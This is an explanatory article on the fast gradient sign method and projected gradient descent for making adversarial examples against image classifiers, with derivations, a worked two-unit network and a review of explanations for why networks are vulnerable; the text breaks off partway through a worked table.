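# The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent: the attacks ADV-ReLU builds on, and how later attacks changed the gradient they follow

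## What does a white-box attacker compute from a neural network?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are methods for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function gives the right labels for a set of examples, such as photographs. FGSM and PGD both follow a gradient, which lists, for each number in the input, how fast the network's error would grow if that number increased. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, while PGD takes many.

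Researchers study such attacks mainly to test systems against a worst-case adversary and to evaluate defences, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The usual result is a robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated limit on the change to each input. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a weak attack can miss an adversarial example that exists, which makes the model look more robust than it is. This gives researchers a reason to keep improving the attacks.

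Liu, Zhou and colleagues proposed one such improvement, ADV-ReLU, in *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020). ADV-ReLU computes the gradient differently at a small share of the network's internal units. It works only inside an existing attack (FGSM, an iterated FGSM or one of three others) because it has no rule for moving the input, so judging it requires knowing how well those attacks perform without it.

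### Scores, probabilities and loss

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel intensities between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The order of the classes stays the same.

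The cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, measures how badly the network does on an input whose right class is y. It is close to zero when the network gives y nearly all the probability and large when it gives y very little. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is right and 2.17 if the second is. Training changes the weights to lower the loss over many examples, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise it.

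The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is p_c for a wrong class c and p_y − 1 for the right class y. If the first class is right, the three derivatives are about −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. To raise the loss, an attacker therefore lowers the right class's logit and raises the others, especially that of the most probable wrong class. When the network is very confident and correct, all of these derivatives are close to zero.

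An attack can raise the loss without causing an error. If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2 ≈ 0.69, the right class has more than half the probability and the prediction is correct. If the loss is above log C, where C is the number of classes, the right class has less than 1/C of the probability and the prediction must be wrong. Between those values, which are 0.69 and 6.9 for 1,000 classes, the prediction may be right or wrong. Some attacks avoid this problem by using the margin m, defined here as the highest wrong logit minus the right logit, which is above zero exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, and list cross-entropy, the difference of logits and a rescaled version of that difference as the losses that most attacks now use.

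### The input gradient and the ReLU

The basic quantity a white-box attacker computes is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the input, with the weights held fixed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, notes that backpropagation computes this gradient efficiently. Training already uses the same algorithm to compute its gradients, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate the input gradient by changing pixels one at a time.

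Backpropagation works because a network is a chain of simple functions. In the standard description that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a non-linear activation function. The most common activation function at the time was the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Write a for the output of the previous layer, W and b for the layer's weights and constants, and h for its output:

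u = W·a + b,  h = ReLU(u) = max(u, 0)

A forward pass evaluates these formulas from the input to the loss and stores every u along the way. The backward pass then runs in the other direction. At each layer it arrives with the derivative of the loss with respect to h, which Liu and colleagues name the inherited gradient, and applies the chain rule twice:

∂L/∂u = ∂L/∂h × ReLU′(u), unit by unit

∂L/∂a = Wᵀ · ∂L/∂u

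The result, ∂L/∂a, is the inherited gradient for the layer before. At the first layer, it is the input gradient. The whole computation takes one forward and one backward pass. Cinà and colleagues measure an attack's computation by counting these passes, because attacks differ in how many they use per step.

The factor ReLU′(u) is 1 when u is positive and 0 when u is negative. An active ReLU passes its inherited gradient back unchanged. An inactive one replaces it with zero, however large it was and however close u was to becoming positive. At exactly zero the derivative does not exist, and the common software libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0 there, as Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, report. In exact arithmetic that choice almost never matters. Rounding makes exact zeros more common: when Bertoin and colleagues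 drew random weights for a small network, swapping the 0 for a 1 altered some computed gradient in 40% of the draws at 32-bit precision, and in none at 64-bit. (These were gradients with respect to the weights, the ones that training uses.)

So the zero derivatives of inactive ReLUs are correct, and the gradient is exact locally. As long as no ReLU switches on or off, each logit of such a network is a linear function of the input, so its gradient gives its change exactly. But an attack usually moves the input far enough to switch some units, and the gradient at the starting point contains no information about what an inactive unit will contribute once it is on. ADV-ReLU addresses this gap between the local derivative and the effect of an actual step.

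### How large a change is

"Slightly" needs a measure. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the individual numbers in the input. Two measures matter most here:

ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_i|

ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_n²)

A limit in ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel, each by no more than a fixed amount. A limit in ℓ2 restricts the total change, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by 8/255, a common limit in tests, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 12.2. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in both, which is over thirty times larger than the first change in ℓ∞ but twelve times smaller in ℓ2. This matters for the ADV-ReLU results because Liu and colleagues limit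 four of their five base attacks in ℓ∞ but report the mean ℓ2 norm of the perturbations.

Neither norm models human vision faithfully, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. They use these norms mainly because earlier work did. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights, so it can run the backward pass. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and at best can send it inputs and read the outputs. NIST's general definition of a white-box attack also includes knowledge of the training data, and its taxonomy classes an attacker who has the weights but not the data as "gray-box". However, NIST's section on adversarial examples requires only the architecture and weights. That definition fits here because computing the input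 gradient doesn't require the training data.

The white-box assumption favors the attacker, since companies often keep their weights private. Carlini and Wagner defend it as conservative and realistic, because an attacker without the weights can train a substitute network and attack that, hoping the adversarial examples transfer to the original network.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the right class and succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular label t, so it lowers the loss computed for t instead. Targeted attacks are harder, and they rule out some trivial successes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, mentions that the image collection ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted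 attack can succeed just by making the network confuse these two similar breeds.

### Two problems, and the first way of solving them

Most gradient-based attacks address one of two optimisation problems. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks into families on this basis. The first problem fixes the budget and asks for the most damage:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The second fixes the damage and asks for the smallest change:

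minimise ‖δ‖ subject to the network misclassifying x + δ

For images, both also require every pixel to stay in its valid range. FGSM and PGD belong to the first family. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD a standard test, describes maximising the loss over an allowed set of perturbations as "precisely the problem of attacking a given neural network". Liu and colleagues instead introduce their work with the smallest-change problem and count a smaller perturbation as the improvement.

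The smallest-change problem gives more information than the fixed-budget one when an attack solves it well. If the smallest successful change is known for every input in a test set, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs whose smallest change exceeds that budget. RobustBench, a public ranking of models built to resist attack, tests each model at a single budget. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 defences for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, moved by at least five places in the ranking at other ℓ2 budgets. But no attack is certain to find the smallest change. A smaller change than the one it finds may exist, so the robust accuracy it yields is an upper bound on the true figure. The same holds for fixed-budget attacks, which may stop short of the highest loss.

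Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and attacked the smallest-change problem directly, in its targeted form and with the ℓ2 norm. The condition that the network must output t is awkward for an optimiser, so they replaced it with a penalty. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, the method minimises

c·‖δ‖₂² + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

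The optimiser was box-constrained L-BFGS, which estimates the function's curvature from successive gradients and keeps each variable within its limits. A large value of the constant c keeps the change small but may leave the prediction as it was, while a small value produces the target label with a bigger change. An outer search therefore tries several values of c, running a full optimisation with many forward and backward passes for each, and keeps the smallest change that produces the target label.

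"First" needs some qualification, because NIST traces attacks on learned classifiers to 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. It also credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding gradient-based attacks in 2013. Their version sought examples that the classifier would get wrong with maximum confidence, so versions of both problems date from 2013.

L-BFGS worked on the leading image networks of its day, but it was slow. Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, a later attack that addresses the smallest-change problem, found slightly smaller perturbations more than 30 times faster. The slowness of L-BFGS mattered most in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout because it trains a network on examples made against its current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues say L-BFGS required too much computation for anyone to experiment much with adversarial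 training.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Two inputs and two ReLU units are enough to show how these attacks behave. Take a two-class network with the margin

m = ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(−0.15 + 2x₁ + x₂) − 4 (version A)

The input starts at (0, 0), and the budget is ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, so each coordinate can move anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The network misclassifies the input when m is above zero, and the attacker tries to make m as large as possible. Version B differs only in the second unit, where the two input weights trade places:

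m = ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(−0.15 + x₁ + 2x₂) − 4 (version B)

At the start, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0 because its input is negative (−0.15). The margin is 1 + 0 − 4 = −3 in both versions, so the network is correct with some room to spare. The backward pass then goes as follows.

| At (0, 0) | First unit, A and B | Second unit, A | Second unit, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 1 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
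| Inherited gradient, ∂m/∂h | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU derivative | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Contribution to the input gradient | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The gradient of m is (1, −1) in both versions, so the attacker increases m by raising x₁ and lowering x₂. Cross-entropy would give the same direction. With two classes, the loss is L = log(1 + exp(m)), which rises whenever m does. Its gradient at the starting point is the gradient of m multiplied by 0.047, the probability of the wrong class.

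The second unit has three times the first one's weight in the margin, and it is barely off. With x₂ left at zero, raising x₁ by more than 0.075 in version A, or 0.15 in version B, would switch it on. Once the unit is on, the two networks respond differently to x₁ and x₂, but an attack that starts at (0, 0) and uses only the gradient there must make the same first move against both.

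## How does the fast gradient sign method work, and why does it take the sign?

FGSM makes one move from the original input and stops. It computes the input gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel value by the full budget ε in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this rule from a linear approximation of the loss, for which the best perturbation has a simple formula.

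### Deriving the step

Write g for the input gradient at x and d for the number of values in the input (three per pixel in a colour image). For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

The attacker can't change L(x, y), so the task is to make the sum as large as possible. An ℓ∞ budget restricts each δ_i to the range from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries do. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately. If g_i is positive the best choice is δ_i = ε, and if g_i is negative it is δ_i = −ε. Either way the term adds ε·|g_i|. The predicted gain in the loss is

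ε·(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε·‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values, is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

The method takes the sign because moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move. A pixel with a small derivative raises the loss less than one with a large derivative, but it should still move by the full ε. Suppose g = (3, 1) and ε = 0.1. The sign step is (0.1, 0.1), and its predicted gain is 0.4. A step along the gradient itself, scaled until it reaches the limit, is (0.1, 0.033), and its predicted gain is only 0.33.

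Taking the sign also discards the overall size of the gradient. In the two-unit network above, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was 0.047 times the gradient of the margin. FGSM takes the same step with either, whereas a step proportional to the gradient would be about 21 times shorter with cross-entropy.

The step may push some pixels outside the range from 0 to 1, and the attacker then clips them back. The derivation still holds after clipping, because each pixel still has its own interval and ends at the best point in it.

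The attack needs only one forward and one backward pass, so Goodfellow and colleagues could afford to use it in adversarial training.

### Other budgets and chosen labels

Under an ℓ2 budget the pixels do compete, because the limit applies to the total δ₁² + … + δ_d². The sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is largest, for a δ of fixed length, when δ points the same way as g. The best step is therefore

δ = ε·g / ‖g‖₂

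with a predicted gain of ε·‖g‖₂. For g = (3, 1) and ε = 0.1 this gives (0.095, 0.032), so the pixel with the larger derivative gets most of the change. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, prefer this version, on the ground that how visible a perturbation is depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change.

For a targeted attack, the step goes down the loss for the chosen label t:

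x_adv = x − ε·sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

Goodfellow and colleagues tried a similar method on a CIFAR-10 network, starting from random noise instead of photographs. After one step towards a chosen class, the network assigned the image to that class 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% for airplanes. They expected worse results on datasets with more classes, since a step towards one class can accidentally make another more likely.

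The ℓ2 length of an FGSM perturbation follows directly from its form. If no entry of the gradient is zero and no pixel needs clipping, every entry of δ is +ε or −ε, so

‖δ‖₂ = √(d·ε²) = ε·√d

For the handwritten digits of MNIST, which have 784 pixels, ε = 0.25 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 7, the maximum within that ℓ∞ budget. A better gradient can correct some of the signs, but this doesn't change the ℓ2 length, apart from the effects of clipping and zero entries, so a substantially shorter perturbation requires a smaller ε. This affects how to interpret the mean ℓ2 norms that Liu and colleagues report for FGSM.

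### Why small changes add up

In the best-known example of the attack, the image classifier GoogLeNet labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after each pixel value changes by ε = 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues chose that figure because it matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, once GoogLeNet has rescaled the pixels. To explain how such a small change can matter, they start with a single linear unit, which outputs w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights.

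The perturbation ε·sign(w) raises the output by ε·‖w‖₁. If the unit has n inputs and the mean size of a weight is m, then

change in output = ε·m·n

The maximum change per pixel stays fixed as n grows, but the change in the output grows in proportion to n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 inputs of a 224 by 224 colour image, the output moves by about 10.5. If that output is a logit and the other logits don't change, the odds of its class against any other rise by a factor of more than 36,000.

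Random noise of the same size barely changes the output. If every weight has size 0.01 and the attacker picks each sign at random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by ε·m·√n, or about 0.03. A classifier can therefore look very stable under noise and still fail against a perturbation whose signs match its weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly. Designers chose ReLUs, and the related maxout units that output the largest of several linear functions, partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If they are right about this near-linearity, the perturbation that works best against a linear model should also do a lot of damage to a deep one.

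For one simple model the perturbation is the best possible. Logistic regression is a two-class classifier with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and no hidden units. Let s = y·(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is

L = log(1 + exp(−s))

A perturbation δ changes s by y·(w·δ), and within the budget s can fall by at most ε·‖w‖₁. The loss rises whenever s falls, so the δ that lowers s the most also raises the loss the most. FGSM finds this δ exactly even though the loss is curved, because the curvature changes the size of the gradient but not the signs of its entries. The predicted rise in the loss can still be far off. If s = 3 and ε·‖w‖₁ = 4, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.19, but the actual rise is 1.26, and s falls to −1, which is a classification error.

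With more than two classes, the fast gradient sign method is no longer guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the size limit, even for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class.

### What the attack did in 2014

The first results were striking. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on several networks that had no defence against it:

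| Network | Test set | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Mean confidence in the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These budgets are large by later standards. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank and that people can still read the altered digits. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to rescaled pixels, so it is not directly comparable with a budget such as 8/255.

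The RBF (radial basis function) network is the least linear of the four because its units respond only to inputs near particular points. It made many errors, but with almost no confidence in them, as the linear account would predict. Its accuracy on ordinary images was too low for it to be a practical replacement.

When Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction, they found wide, unbroken ranges of ε where the network misclassified the image, and the logits changed almost linearly with ε. This counts against the earlier suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that an ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples made against it, which counts against the idea that the errors are quirks of individual networks that would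 average out.

The linear account offers a reason for transfer too: networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so the same signs hurt all of them. For examples made on a maxout network that also fooled a softmax classifier, the two agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network the figure was 54.3%. (Some later attacks make the backward pass more linear in order to improve transfer.)

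The 2014 numbers are a poor measure of today's models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives more recent ones for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, taken from RobustBench, which uses a set of stronger attacks. A standard network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images has 0% robust accuracy. One of the most robust networks examined in the paper reaches 71.07%.

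### One step on the two-unit network

Version A shows how FGSM can fail when an adversarial example exists. The gradient of the margin at (0, 0) is (1, −1) and the budget is 0.5, so FGSM moves to (0.5, −0.5). The linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, which would take the margin from −3 to −2. At the new point,

first unit: 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2

second unit: −0.15 + 2(0.5) − 0.5 = 0.35

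m = 2 + 3(0.35) − 4 = −0.95

The attack gained more than predicted, but the margin is still negative and the network is still right.

The second unit switched on 30% of the way along the step, when x₁ reached 0.15 and x₂ reached −0.15. The gradient then became (1, −1) + 3·(2, 1) = (7, 2), so the attacker should now raise x₂. FGSM keeps lowering it because it uses only the gradient at the starting point. The point (0.5, 0.5), which keeps FGSM's change to x₁ but raises x₂, lies within the same budget and gives m = 1.05, which is an error.

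Against version B, the same step leaves the second unit off. The margin goes to exactly −2, as predicted, and the attack fails again, so an accurate linear approximation along the path doesn't guarantee that the path was a good one.

### Is linearity really the cause?

FGSM works often enough to show that a linear approximation is useful to an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues made the stronger claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but Tanay and Griffin built a counterexample.

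They trained a linear classifier on images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The classifier separated the classes perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. To change its prediction, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, an ℓ∞ perturbation of about 0.5 that anyone would notice. So a linear model with 10,000 inputs can be free of adversarial examples, which means that linearity in high dimensions is not sufficient to cause them, although linear models *can* have them.

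Tanay and Griffin also object to the ε·m·n argument. The unit's ordinary output, w·x, is also a sum over n inputs, so it may grow as fast as the change the perturbation causes. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, at the original 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. The linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes, and having fifty times as many inputs did not make it easier to fool. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

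I would not read too much into that test, one might say, and the reason is how the enlargement works.

Interpolation adds pixels that nearly copy their neighbours, so w·x grows in proportion to n. If the added inputs were independent, centred on zero and unrelated to the weights, w·x would typically grow only like √n, and the original argument would hold. Photographs presumably fall between these cases.

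For a linear classifier, the dispute comes down to one formula. The smallest ℓ∞ budget that changes the answer is

smallest ε = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why the denominator can be large, and Tanay and Griffin use what they call boundary tilting to explain why the numerator can be small in comparison. The boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie. Images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier can put weight on a low-variance direction without changing many of its answers. This tilts the boundary until it runs close to the data. In one of their calculations, one direction has a millionth of the variance of the other, and tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifications.

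Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. The classifier's weights stayed within 3° of the direction between the two average images when it was allowed some training errors, but the angle rose to 87° when it had to fit every image, and faint, noise-like perturbations were then enough to change its answers. They suspected that deep networks have a non-linear version of this problem, but their experiments used only linear classifiers. Kim, Seo and Jeon later conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) that adversarial training removes the tilt.

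### Patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found that adversarial perturbations contain a good deal of information that helps to classify new images. If overfitting were the whole explanation, they should contain none. The team used a standard network to perturb each CIFAR-10 training image towards a target class, then relabelled the image as that class, so the new labels look wrong to a person. They trained a fresh network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

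With randomly chosen targets, the new network scored 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, every image of a given class got the same wrong target, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label, yet the network still scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore include patterns that predict the class in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, which correlate with the right label but can be reversed by a small perturbation.

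This is strong evidence against overfitting as the main cause in deep networks. It is compatible with another kind of tilting, in which a classifier puts weight on low-variance directions because they carry information. Ilyas and colleagues say their results don't rule out other causes.

Later work has narrowed their account. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, trained networks on non-robust features by four methods and compared each result with training on the raw images. Ordinary supervised training did well, but the worst of the four methods reached only 0.307 of its raw-image accuracy on CIFAR-10. With robust features, the worst reached 0.791. Non-robust features therefore look more like shortcuts for supervised classification than general facts about images. The account still stands for supervised classifiers, the usual targets of FGSM.

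Crawford, Khanna and colleagues found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and checked whether a perturbation made for the original also changed the copies' outputs. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations hardly affected the copies, so these perturbations relied on peculiarities of the original network's weights. At larger budgets, most perturbations relied on non-robust features.

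Crawford and colleagues also weakened the evidence for a second result from 2019. Ilyas and colleagues had built a training set meant to keep only robust features, and reported that ordinary training on it gave a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network had a robust accuracy of 2.0% at ε = 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the supposedly robust images.

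### What recent work supports

No single explanation of why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples is generally accepted, as Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge, and as Gorton and Lewis (2025) do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. The most direct evidence is for predictive but fragile patterns, because the relabelling experiment tests what the perturbations contain. Linearity is better supported as an explanation of why one gradient step so often succeeds than of why networks are vulnerable.

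The arithmetic of the linear account reappears in newer proposals. Gorton and Lewis use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, and their small effects on one target feature add up, much as small pixel changes add up in ε·m·n. In toy networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 hidden units, more superposition went with more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of adversarial training there, and only through an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the features account through the hypothesis that adversarially trained models drop non-robust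 features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause. They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with over 90% probability, including inputs that look like noise to people. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this set spreads over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class spread over roughly 10. A set with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, but this correlation doesn't establish which causes the other.

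Their strongest argument against the linear account is that PGD is clearly stronger than FGSM in practice. If the loss were close to linear throughout the budget, FGSM would already find nearly the best perturbation and further steps would add little. Gorton and Lewis measured one difference between the attacks inside ResNet18, an image network, using a tool that splits a layer's activity into separate features. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM examples 128 and PGD examples 351. In the first layer, FGSM had the larger effect, with 46 active features against 40 for PGD and 36 for clean images.

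## What is gained by taking many small steps instead of one?

On version A of the two-unit network, FGSM missed an adversarial example within reach because the best direction for x₂ reversed partway along its single step. An iterative attack takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Each repetition requires another forward pass and another backward pass.

### The basic iterative method

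Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the simplest version. They called it the basic iterative method, and later papers often call it I-FGSM. It works as follows:

1. Start at the original input, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, ∇ₓL(x_t, y).
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α, the step size, according to the sign of its derivative: x′ = x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)).
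4. Clip x′ so that it stays within the budget and the valid pixel range. The result is x_{t+1}.
5. Go back to line 2 until the attack has taken T steps.

For pixel values between 0 and 255, the clipping formula for pixel i is

Clip(x′)_i = min{255, x_i + ε, max{0, x_i − ε, x′_i}}

The inner maximum raises a pixel that has fallen too low, and the outer minimum lowers one that has risen too high. If a pixel starts at 250 and ε is 16, it can end anywhere from 234 to 255. The limits depend on the original x and not on x_t, so the small steps together can't change a pixel by more than ε.

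Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, the smallest change possible in an 8-bit image, and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. This gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose the rule by judgement, to allow enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of its range without the experiments needing too much computation.

Liu and colleagues attribute I-FGSM's power to the gradient changing between steps. Both Mądry and colleagues and Liu and colleagues print the update with the gradient at x, though they clearly mean the gradient at the current point, x_t. Taken literally, the printed formula would repeat the same signs at every step and end exactly where FGSM ends.

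The same paper by Kurakin and colleagues has a targeted variant, the iterative least-likely-class method. It picks the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability for the original image, and then moves towards it:

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t − α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y_LL)))

As in targeted FGSM, each step goes down the loss for the chosen class. Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely class to avoid trivial successes, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. That class is usually very different from the right one, so a successful attack might make the model classify a dog as an airplane. The method also doesn't need the true label.

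### Projected gradient descent

PGD, as Mądry and colleagues use it, has almost the same update:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The other difference is that Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the budget instead of at the original input.

The word "descent" is confusing because the attack raises the loss. Optimisation methods are usually stated for minimisation, and raising L is the same as lowering −L, so Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". For a targeted attack the name is literal, because the attack lowers the loss for the target label. Athalye sets up the targeted problem as raising the log-probability of a chosen label within an ℓ∞ box, and solves it with PGD.

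"Gradient" is loose as well, since the attack uses only the signs. Mądry and colleagues say that this makes the step size easier to choose. Each step moves every pixel by exactly α before projection, however large or small the gradient happens to be. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, give the general rule behind it: choose the allowed perturbation with the largest dot product with the gradient. As with a single step, this gives the sign under an ℓ∞ budget and the gradient divided by its length under an ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 update is therefore

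x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·g / ‖g‖₂), where g = ∇ₓL(x_t, y)

The projection also depends on the norm. "Nearest" means the smallest Euclidean distance, whose square is a sum over pixels. With an ℓ∞ budget each pixel has its own interval, so the nearest allowed point comes from moving each stray pixel back to the closer end of its interval. That is clipping. With an ℓ2 budget the allowed region is a ball around x, and the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre:

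δ becomes δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂)

For δ = (0.6, 0.1) and ε = 0.5, the ℓ∞ projection changes only the first entry, giving (0.5, 0.1), while the ℓ2 projection shrinks both entries by 18%, giving about (0.49, 0.08).

The valid pixel range complicates projection only in the ℓ2 case. With an ℓ∞ budget and a range from 0 to 1, the allowed values for each pixel still form one interval, so a single clip gives the nearest allowed point. Scaling into an ℓ2 ball and then clipping also gives an allowed point, because clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, but that point may not be the nearest one.

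### One attack under three names

So with an ℓ∞ budget, I-FGSM with clipping is the same as PGD started from the original input. Papers don't use the names consistently, though. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) mentions a version of I-FGSM that sets α to ε/T, so it needs no clipping to the budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack that starts at the original input the simplest form of PGD.

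| Attack | Start | Step size | What keeps it within ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, or I-FGSM (Kurakin and colleagues) | Original input | 1 out of 255 | Clipping after each step |
| I-FGSM without clipping (Dong and colleagues) | Original input | ε/T | T steps add up to at most ε |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | Random point within the budget | Chosen separately | Projection after each step |

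The drawback of the rule α = ε/T is that a pixel reaches the edge of its range only if all T signs are the same. If the pixel changes direction, the remaining steps can't make up the lost distance.

### The two-unit network again

I-FGSM finds the adversarial example that FGSM missed on version A. With ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the run goes like this:

| Step | Point (x₁, x₂) | Input to the second unit | Margin m | Gradient of m here |
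|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.15 | −3 | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.05 | −2.8 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.05 | −2.45 | (7, 2) |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.35 | −1.55 | (7, 2) |
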